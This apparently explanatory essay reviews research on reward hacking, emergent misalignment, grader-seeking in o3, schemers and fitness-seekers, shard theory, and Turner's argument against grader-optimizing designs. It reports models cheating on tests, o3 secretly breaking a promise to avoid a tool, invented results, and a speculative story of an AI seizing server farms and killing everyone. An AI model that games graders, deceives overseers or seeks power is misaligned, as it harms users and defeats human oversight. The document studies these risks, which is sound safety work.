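All these experiments began with deliberately bad examples or a grader that rewarded bad answers. Developers worry more about reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in coding environments from the company's production training. They first taught a model about possible hacks, in one version by training it on invented documents that described them, and then rewarded the hacks it used during reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the resulting models showed strong and consistent misalignment on unrelated tests, including sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Preventing the hacking, using varied safety training, and telling the model during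 training that hacking was acceptable each reduced the misalignment.

That last remedy is easier to explain by what the hacking implies about the model's character than by the hacking itself, and a simple theory of reinforced habits wouldn't suggest it. Later attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have had mixed success.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to hack under most settings when the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them. Two of the four learned to hack when they knew about the hacks only from about 70,000 invented documents. Broad misalignment was inconsistent. In the runs that relied on documents, the models that hacked scored 5.7% to 12.8% on a combined measure of misalignment,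 and much of that came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague. They gave misaligned answers to the questions from Betley's original study only about 2 to 4% of the time. The documents also made two models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its experiment.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of coding tasks without the documents or the hints, leaving the models to discover the hacks themselves. Both learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. However, the training made essentially no difference to their results on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov also warned the models during training that hacking was evil, hoping that disobeying would make them more misaligned, but this made almost no difference either.

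The cheating spread to new tasks, but unevenly. In one unfamiliar maze task, the models could have inspected the program that calculated their reward and found a weakness in it. They usually didn't inspect the program, but when they came across the weakness, they used it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive for reward. This result fits shard theory better than any other result on language models.

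A less interesting possibility, which Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge, is that the training was too short or too narrow to produce anything more general. The two models could still become broadly misaligned, as they did when fine-tuned on bad examples. One possible explanation for the difference is that documents about reward hacking teach a model to associate it with a malicious character, as a single trait, while a model that only learns many separate tricks by trial and error makes no such connection. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a model to hack real coding tasks, and it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

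### The same behaviour from different motives

A model that cheats may have reward as its goal, or it may only have learned some tricks. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model to lay out the possibilities. They treat training as a process that selects among patterns of thinking. They predict which patterns will drive a model after training by asking which ones lead to actions that cause training to keep them.

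In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that do well by this standard:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence over the deployed model, for its own sake.
- A schemer has some unrelated long-term goal and plays along in training so that it can pursue the goal later.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward, such as pleasing the user or passing the visible tests.

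Reward-seekers, schemers and kludges can all behave identically during training. Afterward, a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, including ones its designers never imagined, and a schemer might try to take power. A kludge would be less likely to do anything so unprecedented. Shard theory predicts that training will produce something like a kludge, but the selection model doesn't single it out. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, because the goal is simple and doesn't require reasoning about how high scores serve some further purpose.

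The selection model improves on the claim that training produces good motives because it rewards good behaviour. But it has the same weakness that Turner found in Chan's argument, that training can only select among patterns that actually arise. Mallen says that the selection model leaves out many of the specific ways motives form, as well as the effect of an AI model's own reflection, which might matter most. Researchers can therefore use the selection model to decide which motives to test for, but not to determine which of them a given network has.

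### Do language models seek reward?

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines o3, a reasoning model that the company trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. It traces how often the model's written reasoning dealt with graders, rewards or monitoring that the task didn't mention. This kind of reasoning increased during a stretch of capability training that came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared where the length hardly changed.

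Thinking about a grader is different from wanting its approval, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found thoughts about the grader alongside both good and bad behaviour. Even if o3 was learning to care about its grader, they found no sign of the malicious personas that appear in emergent misalignment.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, and trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. A model that serves its users should write in the users' style in both cases, while a model that seeks reward should follow the grader. The two preferences must conflict because a model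 that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

They applied this to four snapshots of o3, taken between the early and late stages of the same capability training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over fourteen coding tests, grew during training. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

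The clearest result came from a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its coding task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
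|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The belief that honesty earned reward made it honest. A second test, on falsifying records, gave a similar pattern.

These results count against Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce direct reward-seeking. Nobody told o3 to care about graders, and its sensitivity to them grew as it learned to solve problems. The results fit a possibility that Turner raised in 2022 but thought unlikely, in which thoughts about reward are present across so many tasks that training keeps strengthening them. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled attempts at training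 tasks, even where the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

The o3 experiment covers a single training run, mostly short coding tasks, and snapshots from before safety training. The invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so it doesn't separate fitness-seekers from schemers.

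Safety training reduced reasoning about graders and oversight much more in one test than in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late snapshot with the o3 that OpenAI released. In the test on falsifying records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Where it fell sharply, they could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. Such reasoning is rare in everyday use, and they confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in one sample.

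Højmark and colleagues also tested two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, built on the same two open models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. Learning to hack made both more sensitive to the grader's preferences. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. They take this as a sign of a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov saw only a toolkit for reward hacking.

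Both descriptions could be accurate if a model's drive to satisfy a grader depends on the situation. It might be strong in coding tasks that resemble training and weak in an unfamiliar maze. Højmark and colleagues allow for this, and treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a particular range of tasks rather than as a fixed trait. In that case the models have a reward shard, and shard theory is right about the form of their values, although Turner underestimated how easily models could come to value reward. The difference between a situational value and a fixed trait matters less as training expands. If nearly every training task has a grader, a value that is active whenever a grader might be present will be active almost all the time.

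Even then, it would have to compete with the model's other goals. In one transcript from the promise test, chosen by the researchers as a vivid example, the late snapshot recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It also expected the grader to fail any answer that didn't pass the tests. It promised not to use the tool, used it anyway, and didn't tell the user.

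## How several values produce one decision

In the promise test, o3 had one reason to avoid the forbidden tool and another to use it, and it could not act on both. An agent with many values will constantly face such conflicts, so shard theory needs to explain how they end in a single action. Pope and Turner call the process bidding, in which an active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely. The juice shard, for example, makes plans more likely if they resemble those that led to juice in the past. The term is a metaphor, because there is no auction and a shard need not represent the other shards.

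### From bids to a plan

The agent that could reach or wait already did something like this. If rewards had tied redness to reaching, seeing something red raised the score for reaching, and that increase is about the simplest possible bid. But the agent responded only to what was in front of it, whereas someone who decides to buy juice tomorrow is responding to a prediction.

In an agent that plans, shards bid on predicted results. Turner describes the steps in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a speculative story about training an AI to make large numbers of diamonds. The agent starts with a rough plan, and its world model predicts the results. The active shards then bid for or against the plan, and the agent changes it and predicts again. In Turner's everyday example, a person starts with the plan of staying in their room. Changing the plan to going to the kitchen produces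 new predictions, and the person can then add further steps.

All the shards use the same planner and world model, so a shard needs no planning ability of its own. The diamond shard only has to respond to predicted diamonds. This explains how an agent could adopt a plan unlike any that had earned it a reward. In Turner's story, nobody rewards the AI for seizing server farms, but the diamond shard supports the plan because the world model predicts that it will lead to more diamonds.

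A good planner also has to predict its own values, since a shard that is inactive now may become active halfway through the plan. Turner imagines someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they picture themselves walking past the bag and out of the house but don't foresee the craving, they will wrongly expect to leave without eating. An agent that learns to predict what it will see and do therefore learns something about its own shards.

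A simple formula for bidding is:

Support(plan) = Σ a_i(s) × v_i(predicted results of the plan)

Here a_i(s) is how active value i is in the agent's present situation s, and v_i is how well the predicted results satisfy that value. Pope and Turner don't commit to this formula, and a real network might combine bids in some other way. The formula looks a lot like a utility function with several terms, except that the weights change with the situation in which the agent is deciding.

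### One agent, two choices

Suppose an assistant has promised a user an analysis by noon and has run out of time. It can admit that the analysis is unfinished or invent the missing results. Admitting it scores 1 on honesty and 0.2 on task completion, and inventing results scores 0.2 on honesty and 1 on completion. In ordinary conversation, honesty has a weight of 0.8 and completion 0.2. In a coding environment like the ones used in training, the weights are reversed.

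| Plan | Support in conversation | Support in the coding environment |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that the analysis is unfinished | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| Invent the missing results | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84 |

The assistant tells the truth in conversation and invents results in the coding environment. No fixed pair of weights produces both choices. If honesty always had weight w and completion had weight 1 − w, admitting the truth would score 0.2 + 0.8w and inventing results would score 1 − 0.8w. Admitting the truth scores higher only when w is above 0.5, and inventing results scores higher only when w is below 0.5. At 0.5 the plans tie, so nothing would make the choice depend on the situation. A more complicated function of the two scores wouldn't help either, because it would have to rank each outcome above the other.

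A maximizer can also choose differently in different situations, so a changed choice isn't always a sign of contextual values. If it cared about people's health, it would be more careful about the truth when advising a doctor than when helping a novelist, because a mistake would do more harm. The example rules out this explanation by assuming that the same user receives the same analysis and suffers the same consequences in both settings. Tests of real models need similar controls. Dubiński and colleagues came fairly close when they asked their models the same questions and changed only the format of the answer. Their models became far more misaligned, although the new format hardly changed the stakes.

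### Whether this escapes maximizing

A determined theorist can still describe the assistant as a maximizer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives a recipe in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that works for any agent whatever. Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be its next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

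The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other behavior would score less. So the assistant maximizes this function perfectly, because it ranks telling the truth highest after a conversation and making things up highest after a coding task. By this standard, a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A are also perfect maximizers, though neither seems to want anything.

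Shah was answering an argument that superintelligent AI must be dangerous. According to that argument, a very intelligent agent would avoid the sure losses that come from violating expected utility theory, so it would look like an expected-utility maximizer. Shah accepts that it would, but points out that the twitching robot looks like one too. To conclude that an AI would gather resources and resist being switched off, we must also assume that it pursues goals. Omohundro assumes this in his argument about basic drives.

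The familiar warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic also depends on the kind of function. If a function built by Shah's recipe mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which a person stubs a toe, the result is a stubbed toe. A mistake about a broad concept, such as what it means for people's lives to go well, could be catastrophic because the agent would apply it everywhere. Turner's mathematical work on power-seeking supports this distinction. If utilities are random across complete histories of actions and observations, the best policy tends to look like random twitching, with no general tendency to seek power.

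Shah's recipe is also a problem for shard theory. It shows that every agent maximizes some utility function, so the claim that a shard-based agent maximizes none is false. Defenders of the theory have to make a narrower claim, that no simple function over outcomes predicts what the agent will do. A function that refuted this claim would have to be simple, because a complicated one could just list every choice the agent has made. It would also have to predict choices that nobody used to construct it.

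We could repair the failed function for the assistant by adding a rule that completion counts for more in coding environments. The new function would fit both choices and might predict others. But suppose the best plan available in conversation scores 0.84 and the best plan in coding environments scores only 0.6. An agent that really maximized the function would then try to spend its time in conversation. The assistant has no such motive. Its situation changes how much it cares about completion, but it doesn't care which situation it is in. A researcher could test for this by letting a model choose its next setting.

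The maze network shows how hard it can be to decide between the two descriptions. Turner's group suspected that the mouse's priorities changed as it moved, which would be difficult to explain with one fixed goal. But they also proposed a fairly simple utility function that might account for two of the patterns they had found. The function assigns value at every step to being near the top right corner, plus a constant bonus for sharing a square with the cheese. It gives less weight to later steps and treats the run as continuing after the mouse reaches the cheese. The group doubted that this function would hold up under detailed testing, but thought it deserved a fair chance.

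In a later debate, Turner argued that one can nearly always find some reward function that fits an agent's behaviour afterwards, so we should compare predictions made beforehand. Countless goals were consistent with the mouse's training, including absurd ones such as running to the bottom left whenever the cheese is somewhere new. A random one of these would almost never make the mouse seek both the cheese and the corner. Turner had predicted roughly that behaviour by assuming that the network would come to value things that had coincided with reward. This refutes the idea that training picks at random among all the goals that fit, but the simple function that the group proposed remains a possible explanation.

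Training doesn't treat all utility functions equally, which gives people who expect maximizers a good answer to Shah. An environment that rewards finished tasks and won games will weed out agents that twitch or run in circles. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Shah in 2021 that pressure towards coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely even if it rules nothing out. Her reply is compatible with Shah's claim, because it relies on how agents come to exist and not on the theorems alone. Shah also agrees that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would probably pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

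Turner's diamond story includes a case of this pressure. The trainers offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so they reward the AI for taking it and penalize it for taking the safe option. Turner expects this to make the AI more like a diamond maximizer, at least in similar choices. He also expects ordinary training to strengthen whichever parts of the diamond shard pursue diamonds most aggressively, because those parts lead to the most reward. An agent can therefore have several values and still come to treat one of them more and more like a quantity to maximize.

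### The gap between reflexes and negotiators

According to *Shard Theory*, the shards in a large network can be intelligent enough that it makes sense to model them as negotiating with one another. This might explain akrasia (acting against one's better judgment) and how moral reflection changes people's values. In the diamond story, the AI's shards eventually reach what Turner calls a values handshake, settling on a single utility function that is active in every situation.

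One critic complained that shard theory describes the beginning and end of this process but not the middle. At first there are simple rules, such as going to a diamond if one is nearby. Later there are shards with their own beliefs and desires, which make deals with each other. AI researchers had long supposed that an advanced system would start out as a collection of rules of thumb and end up as a rational agent, but could not explain the transition. The critic thought shard theory improved on earlier pictures but still didn't explain how simple rules inside an agent become rational shards. The objection also threatens the hope for AI that doesn't maximize. If every mature shard is a rational agent with its own goal, an agent made of shards contains several maximizers instead of one.

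Pope and Turner guessed that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Another critic thought the theory's defenders were avoiding its most interesting question, which was how such simple parts combine into larger ones that pursue goals more and more deliberately. In people, for instance, ordinary concern for others sometimes develops into a utilitarian outlook that judges everything by its effect on total welfare.

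Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He had some unpublished ideas, including one from an applicant to his mentoring program about how a value for novelty might form. He was also trying to sketch in rough code how a shard-based agent would plan while reflecting on itself. When the second critic raised the gap, Turner denied ignoring it and pointed to the diamond story. He added that he had burned out before getting beyond introductory material.

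The shared planner in the diamond story fills part of the gap, because it can turn a crude preference for diamonds into an elaborate plan. Negotiation between shards is harder to explain. For two shards to make a deal, the agent has to represent what each would gain and keep to the terms later, when only one of them may be active. The juice pouch story doesn't show how rewards would produce these abilities.

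An early sketch of such a negotiation describes someone with ordinary scruples about killing and stealing who has to choose a charity. Those scruples give little guidance about charities, so the person considers utilitarianism, which offers much more. But utilitarianism also has implications about when to kill and steal, so the person looks for conflicts between the new value and the old ones. For each conflict, they can revise the new value, restrict it to questions about charity, or give it up. This is recognizably how people do moral philosophy, but it takes a whole person with language and memory, and the sketch leaves open how shards could do it.

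Garrett Baker tried to make bidding more precise in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* (2022), which treats shards as players whose bargaining power depends on the context. Baker suggested looking for shards by recording which parts of a network are most active in each context, since a shard should be most active where it has the most power. Researchers could then try to predict the network's actions from the shards they found. A reader replied that they couldn't see what this achieved or how it would test the theory. Researchers later did something similar with the eleven cheese channels in the maze experiments, but that network had no memory, so it can't show how shards would bargain.

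Chan's complaint that nobody has defined a shard also matters here. One researcher asked Turner whether a shard is a rule for choosing actions, a utility function that applies only in certain contexts, or something else. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision.

### Whether different values would agree on gaining power

The assistant's two values disagree about inventing results, but they could agree on something worse. Suppose that the assistant can also break into other computers and use them to finish the analysis properly before noon. The user would get a truthful and nearly complete report, so this plan scores 0.9 on honesty and 0.9 on completion. (That assumes the honesty shard responds only to false statements. A broader form of honesty would also count against breaking in secretly.)

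| Plan | Support in conversation | Support in the coding environment |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that the analysis is unfinished | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Invent the missing results | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Take over more computers, then finish | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same takeover, with a bid of 0.2 against overreach | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The takeover now wins in both situations. Changing the weights does little to prevent this, because the takeover wins unless one of the two values has more than 87.5% of the total weight. This is instrumental convergence inside a single agent. When a plan serves one value at the expense of another, the second value counts against it. But extra resources help with almost anything, so most of the agent's values count in favor of acquiring them and few count against it.

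Turner evidently didn't think having several values would be enough to make an AI safe. The AI in the diamond story has shards for diamonds, power, reward, games and human approval. It realizes that stealing diamonds early would be unwise, so it waits until it is strong enough, then takes over the world's server farms and kills everyone. The shard for human approval is too weak to prevent this because human approval caused few of the AI's rewards. Turner allowed this ending because the exercise was only about whether simple training methods could make an AI care about a chosen thing.

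The result in the table depends on adding the bids. If only the most active value's bids counted, the takeover would lose in both situations, by 0.9 to 1. Addition favours plans that score fairly well on every value, and seizing resources will often be such a plan. Shard theory has no rule for combining bids, so we can't use it to predict whether an agent with these two values would take over the computers.

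A value against overreach would also change the outcome under addition. In the table, a bid of 0.2 against the takeover returns the assistant to its earlier choices, and any bid above 0.06 would do the same. The new value would prevent only the takeover, so the assistant would still invent results in the coding environment. The value also has to be active wherever a takeover is possible. If training had penalized overreach only in conversation, the assistant would still choose the takeover in the coding environment.

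The bid against the takeover also has to be larger when the agent stands to gain more. Suppose the stolen computers would let the assistant finish a thousand analyses. If the completion value grew in proportion to the number of analyses, its score would rise from 0.9 to 900, and the bid in the coding environment would have to be more than 719. If the score instead rose by 0.1 with each tenfold increase, following the logarithmic pattern that Pope and Turner suggested for people's willingness to pay to protect children, it would reach only 1.2, and a bid slightly above 0.3 would be enough. Thorstad's rapid swamping, in which one good outweighs even that kind of harm, is therefore a much greater danger if an agent's values add up outcomes than if its responses level off. Training on gambles like the one with five diamonds would tend to make an agent add up outcomes.

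A value against overreach could also take effect earlier. The assistant begins with a rough idea and works out the details only if its values support the idea. If the value against overreach counted against breaking into computers as soon as the idea came up, the assistant might never discover that the finished plan would score 0.9.

### Power for its own sake

Training might also produce a value that favours power directly. Turner's *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (2024) argues that because people will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some form of power, training will repeatedly reward agents for actions that gain them power. Turner expects these rewards to strengthen the computations behind those actions, and thinks there is a decent chance that some of those computations will favour power for the AI itself and not only for the user's benefit. The reasoning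 is the same as for the juice shard, with money or computing resources in place of the juice.

A mild form of such a value would be more wasteful than dangerous. The AI might reserve more computing power than it needs, bargain so aggressively that it loses the user future business, or move a little of the user's money into its own account. With a stronger form, the AI might copy itself to another set of computers and explain that it can serve the user best if nobody can interrupt it. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people. The AI wouldn't need a secret long-term plan, and it might care about its user and believe its own explanation.

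Suppose, in the assistant example, that the other computers are unreliable, so the takeover scores only 0.7 on both honesty and completion. It then loses in both situations, with support of 0.70 against 0.84. If a power shard adds a bid of 0.2, the takeover's support rises to 0.90 and it wins, although it is no longer the best way to do anything the user asked for. The power shard would also make the AI harder to correct, because it would remain even if someone removed the instrumental reason for seeking power by changing the task or making the resources useless for it.

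The writer Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and the instrumental drives that people already worried about. An agent that has to handle all sorts of tasks, set by billions of people, should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing power even if it can't say what they are for. People buy insurance for the same reason. Gwern also argued that a chain of reasons has to end somewhere. A muscle could be said to have an intrinsic desire to contract when told to, but its movements still serve a further purpose. Turner answered that the agent as a whole comes to want power. He described its small parts as pieces of an algorithm and did not attribute desires to them.

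Gwern is right that the mild examples fit both explanations, because prudence alone would lead an agent to keep a reserve. Turner predicted that agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in unfamiliar settings without any larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions were already true and that an ordinary flexible agent would behave this way anyway. A better test would offer an agent resources that plainly can't help with any task it might receive, and that would leave its user somewhat worse off if it took them. An agent that was only being prudent should turn them down.

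Turner thinks the usual kinds of oversight will struggle to prevent the problem. These methods reward good results or sensible steps, but an AI that gains access to a server to complete its task will often take the same steps and get the same results as one that likes having access. Rewarding those steps could strengthen either motive. Turner therefore hopes to find training methods that base rewards partly on the network's internal activations, where the two motives might look different.

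## Why wanting high-rated plans differs from wanting good results

If rewards for good results can also strengthen a desire for power, designers might prefer an AI that proposes plans to a judge, either a person or a program, and wants the judge to score them highly. Several well-known proposals in alignment research work roughly like this. Turner argued against them in 2022 in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. He argued against them again in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* because many readers had missed the point of the first essay.

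### The actor and the grader

Turner's example is an AI that is meant to make diamonds. One part of it, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce and gives it a score. The argument has four premises:

1. Training works as intended, so the actor wants only one thing, which is to find plans that the grader scores highly.
2. The grader makes mistakes, so some plans that would produce few diamonds get high scores.
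3. Among a very large number of possible plans, some of these mistaken scores are higher than the score of any honest plan.
4. A capable actor will find such a plan and prefer it.

The actor then doesn't make diamonds, even though the designers gave it exactly the motive they intended. Few people would deny that graders make mistakes, so the dispute is mostly about the third and fourth premises. Turner supports them by imagining a very good grader, a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce. Because human minds have weaknesses and the number of possible plans is astronomical, some long sequence of actions would impair the judges' thinking and lead them to stop early and write down a huge number.

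An actor can exploit a grader without tampering with anything. For example, a plan's score could be the rating Albert Einstein would have given it after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the actor can't bribe or threaten him, but it could still look for a plan that would have misled him.

Turner expects the same failure with goals as simple as planting flowers or moving a single strawberry, and concludes that the design causes it, not the complexity of human values. A reader pointed out that a rule could avoid the failure by giving 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed that no plan could fool this rule. But such rules work only when the designers already know which plan they want, and much of the point of advanced AI is to find plans that people couldn't have written down.

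### Two schoolboys

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son is wasting his time at school. Suppose she can choose what he will care about. She could make him what Turner calls a value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well, or an evaluation-child, who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

At first the two boys behave alike. The mother is cleverer than her son, so the evaluation-child's best way to get a high rating is to work. Then he learns that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. Eventually he understands her judgment well enough to write it as a program. He discovers that if he covers a blackboard in certain scribbles and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a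 rating of ten million, while good behavior gets an eight or a nine. He cares only about her rating, so he has no reason to do his homework instead.

The value-child makes predictions and plans too. When he arrives at school, his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays with them, he will daydream about the game in math class and learn less. His values count against staying, so he asks another boy about a homework problem and walks away. He is trying to learn more in class, not looking for the plan he would rate as most hardworking. The scribbles don't tempt him because they aren't work.

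The value-child can still make terrible mistakes. One of Turner's correspondents imagined the child reading about neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. But the value-child would want someone to point out the error, because he wants to learn and the operation would kill him. The evaluation-child wants plans that his mother would rate highly, so he can benefit from errors in her judgment.

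### Three uses of ratings

Turner's argument still allows trainers to use ratings to decide which behavior to reinforce, because this need not make high ratings the agent's goal. For example, if people train a simulated figure to do backflips by rating its attempts, it may learn to do backflips without learning anything about the people who rate it.

An agent can use ratings to choose a plan without making high ratings its goal, as people do when they go with the plan that feels best. Turner criticizes grader-optimizers, which are agents whose goal is a high rating. A grader-optimizer would accept a dull plan for the day if the plan would trick it into giving top marks, while a person who wants to have fun would turn such a plan down.

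Using ratings in planning can still be harmful. Turner also objects to an agent that goes through every possible plan and picks the one with the highest rating, because that search would find plans rated higher than they deserve even if no part of the agent wanted to find them. The alignment writer Wei Dai asked whether an agent that considers fewer plans isn't doing the same thing on a smaller scale. Turner answered that he rarely considers more than three plans, and that most of his planning happens when his habits bring those three to mind. A search that small does carry less risk, and we can calculate how much less under simple assumptions.

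### How much the winner is overrated

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the top-rated option to be overrated, and it grows with the number of options searched. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that selection produces this effect when people take imperfect estimates at face value. *Optimizer's curse*, a short online introduction, reproduces their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but picking the highest estimate also picks the highest error, so that estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

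For n equally good plans, the average error of the winner is

E(n) = n × ∫ x × Φ(x)^(n−1) × φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. The integral takes every possible error x, multiplies it by the chance that one particular plan has that error while the other n − 1 plans all have smaller ones, and adds up the results. The factor of n is there because any of the n plans could have the largest error. This is a special case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute it. The last column of the table adds a different kind of error by supposing that one plan in a million completely fools the grader.

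| Plans searched | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations | Chance that the search includes a plan that completely fools the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 63% |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | Almost 100% |

If rating errors are normally distributed, the overrating of the top-rated plan grows very slowly with the number of plans compared. For n plans, it is less than √(2 ln n) standard deviations. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of a hundred steps has 10^100 possible plans, but if it compared them all, the top-rated plan would be overrated by less than 21.5 standard deviations.

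More searching can also find plans that really are better. Suppose the plans' true values and the rating errors are both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the top-rated plan's lead in rating over a typical plan is then real. The true value of the top-rated plan is about 2.3 standard deviations above average when there are a thousand plans, and about 3.4 when there are a million. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some figures in their original paper, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. An option far better than the others will usually win despite the errors. So if errors were normal and independent of the plans' true values, an agent that searched more would be more disappointed but would still get better results.

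This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³. Searching a million plans instead of a thousand then makes the largest error about ten times as big, while with normal errors it grows only by about half. If the true values are still normal, the top-rated plan in a large enough search almost always has an enormous error, and its true value is on average hardly better than that of a plan picked at random. The last column of the table shows a similar danger. An agent that searches ten billion plans can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of being fooled, though someone who considers only three plans can.

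These figures assume that the agent comes across errors by chance. But an actor that understands its grader can work out which plans the grader overrates and choose them. Turner's argument therefore depends on whether the grader badly overrates some plans and whether the actor can find them. The formula for normally distributed errors doesn't show either.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian statistics to discount high estimates in advance. When true values and errors vary equally, the right discount is to halve each estimate's distance from the average. The agent will then no longer be disappointed, but it will still choose the same plan, because halving every distance doesn't change the ranking. Discounting changes the choice only if the agent knows that some estimates are less reliable than others. Turner adds that the method relies on the agent's assumptions about the values and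 errors, and that a wide enough search will find plans for which those assumptions are badly wrong.

A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argued that an agent that can think about its own methods would foresee that a search over all plans would end in one that fooled it, and so would give up that way of searching. An agent that wants diamonds has good reason to do this, but an agent that wants high ratings does not, because the plan that fooled it would still be rated highly.

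### The designs that Turner rules out

Turner recommends giving up on every scheme that motivates an agent to get high scores from a grader. The main examples are:

- An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly.
- In approval-based amplification, the overseer has AI assistance, so that it can judge plans it couldn't judge alone. Turner objects to this if the agent's final goal is a high rating from the assisted overseer.
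- Indirect normativity means specifying an AI's goals through some procedure instead of listing them. In the version Turner rejects, the AI looks for plans that an idealized judge would rate highly, such as a simulation of what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Turner expects little trouble of this kind when an approval-directed agent has only a few possible actions, but if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he thinks a smart agent will find some that seriously mislead the overseer. He also makes an exception for an AI that works out which program a wise and altruistic group of designers would recommend, runs it, and shuts itself off. A reader objected that an idealized judge could give full marks to this plan and zero to all others, so deferring to the judge should be at least as safe. Turner called this a good point but still tentatively preferred his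 own version, because the judge might not be able to tell whether a plan really ran the recommended program or a dangerous one made to look like it.

Turner doubts that small changes would rescue these designs. An agent could accept any plan that scores above some threshold, but bad plans can pass the threshold too. It could quantilize, which means picking at random from the top few percent of some ordinary range of plans, but someone would have to find a range whose top few percent were good. Designers could also make the grader smarter whenever the actor gets smarter, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner replies that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and writes plans to mislead it.

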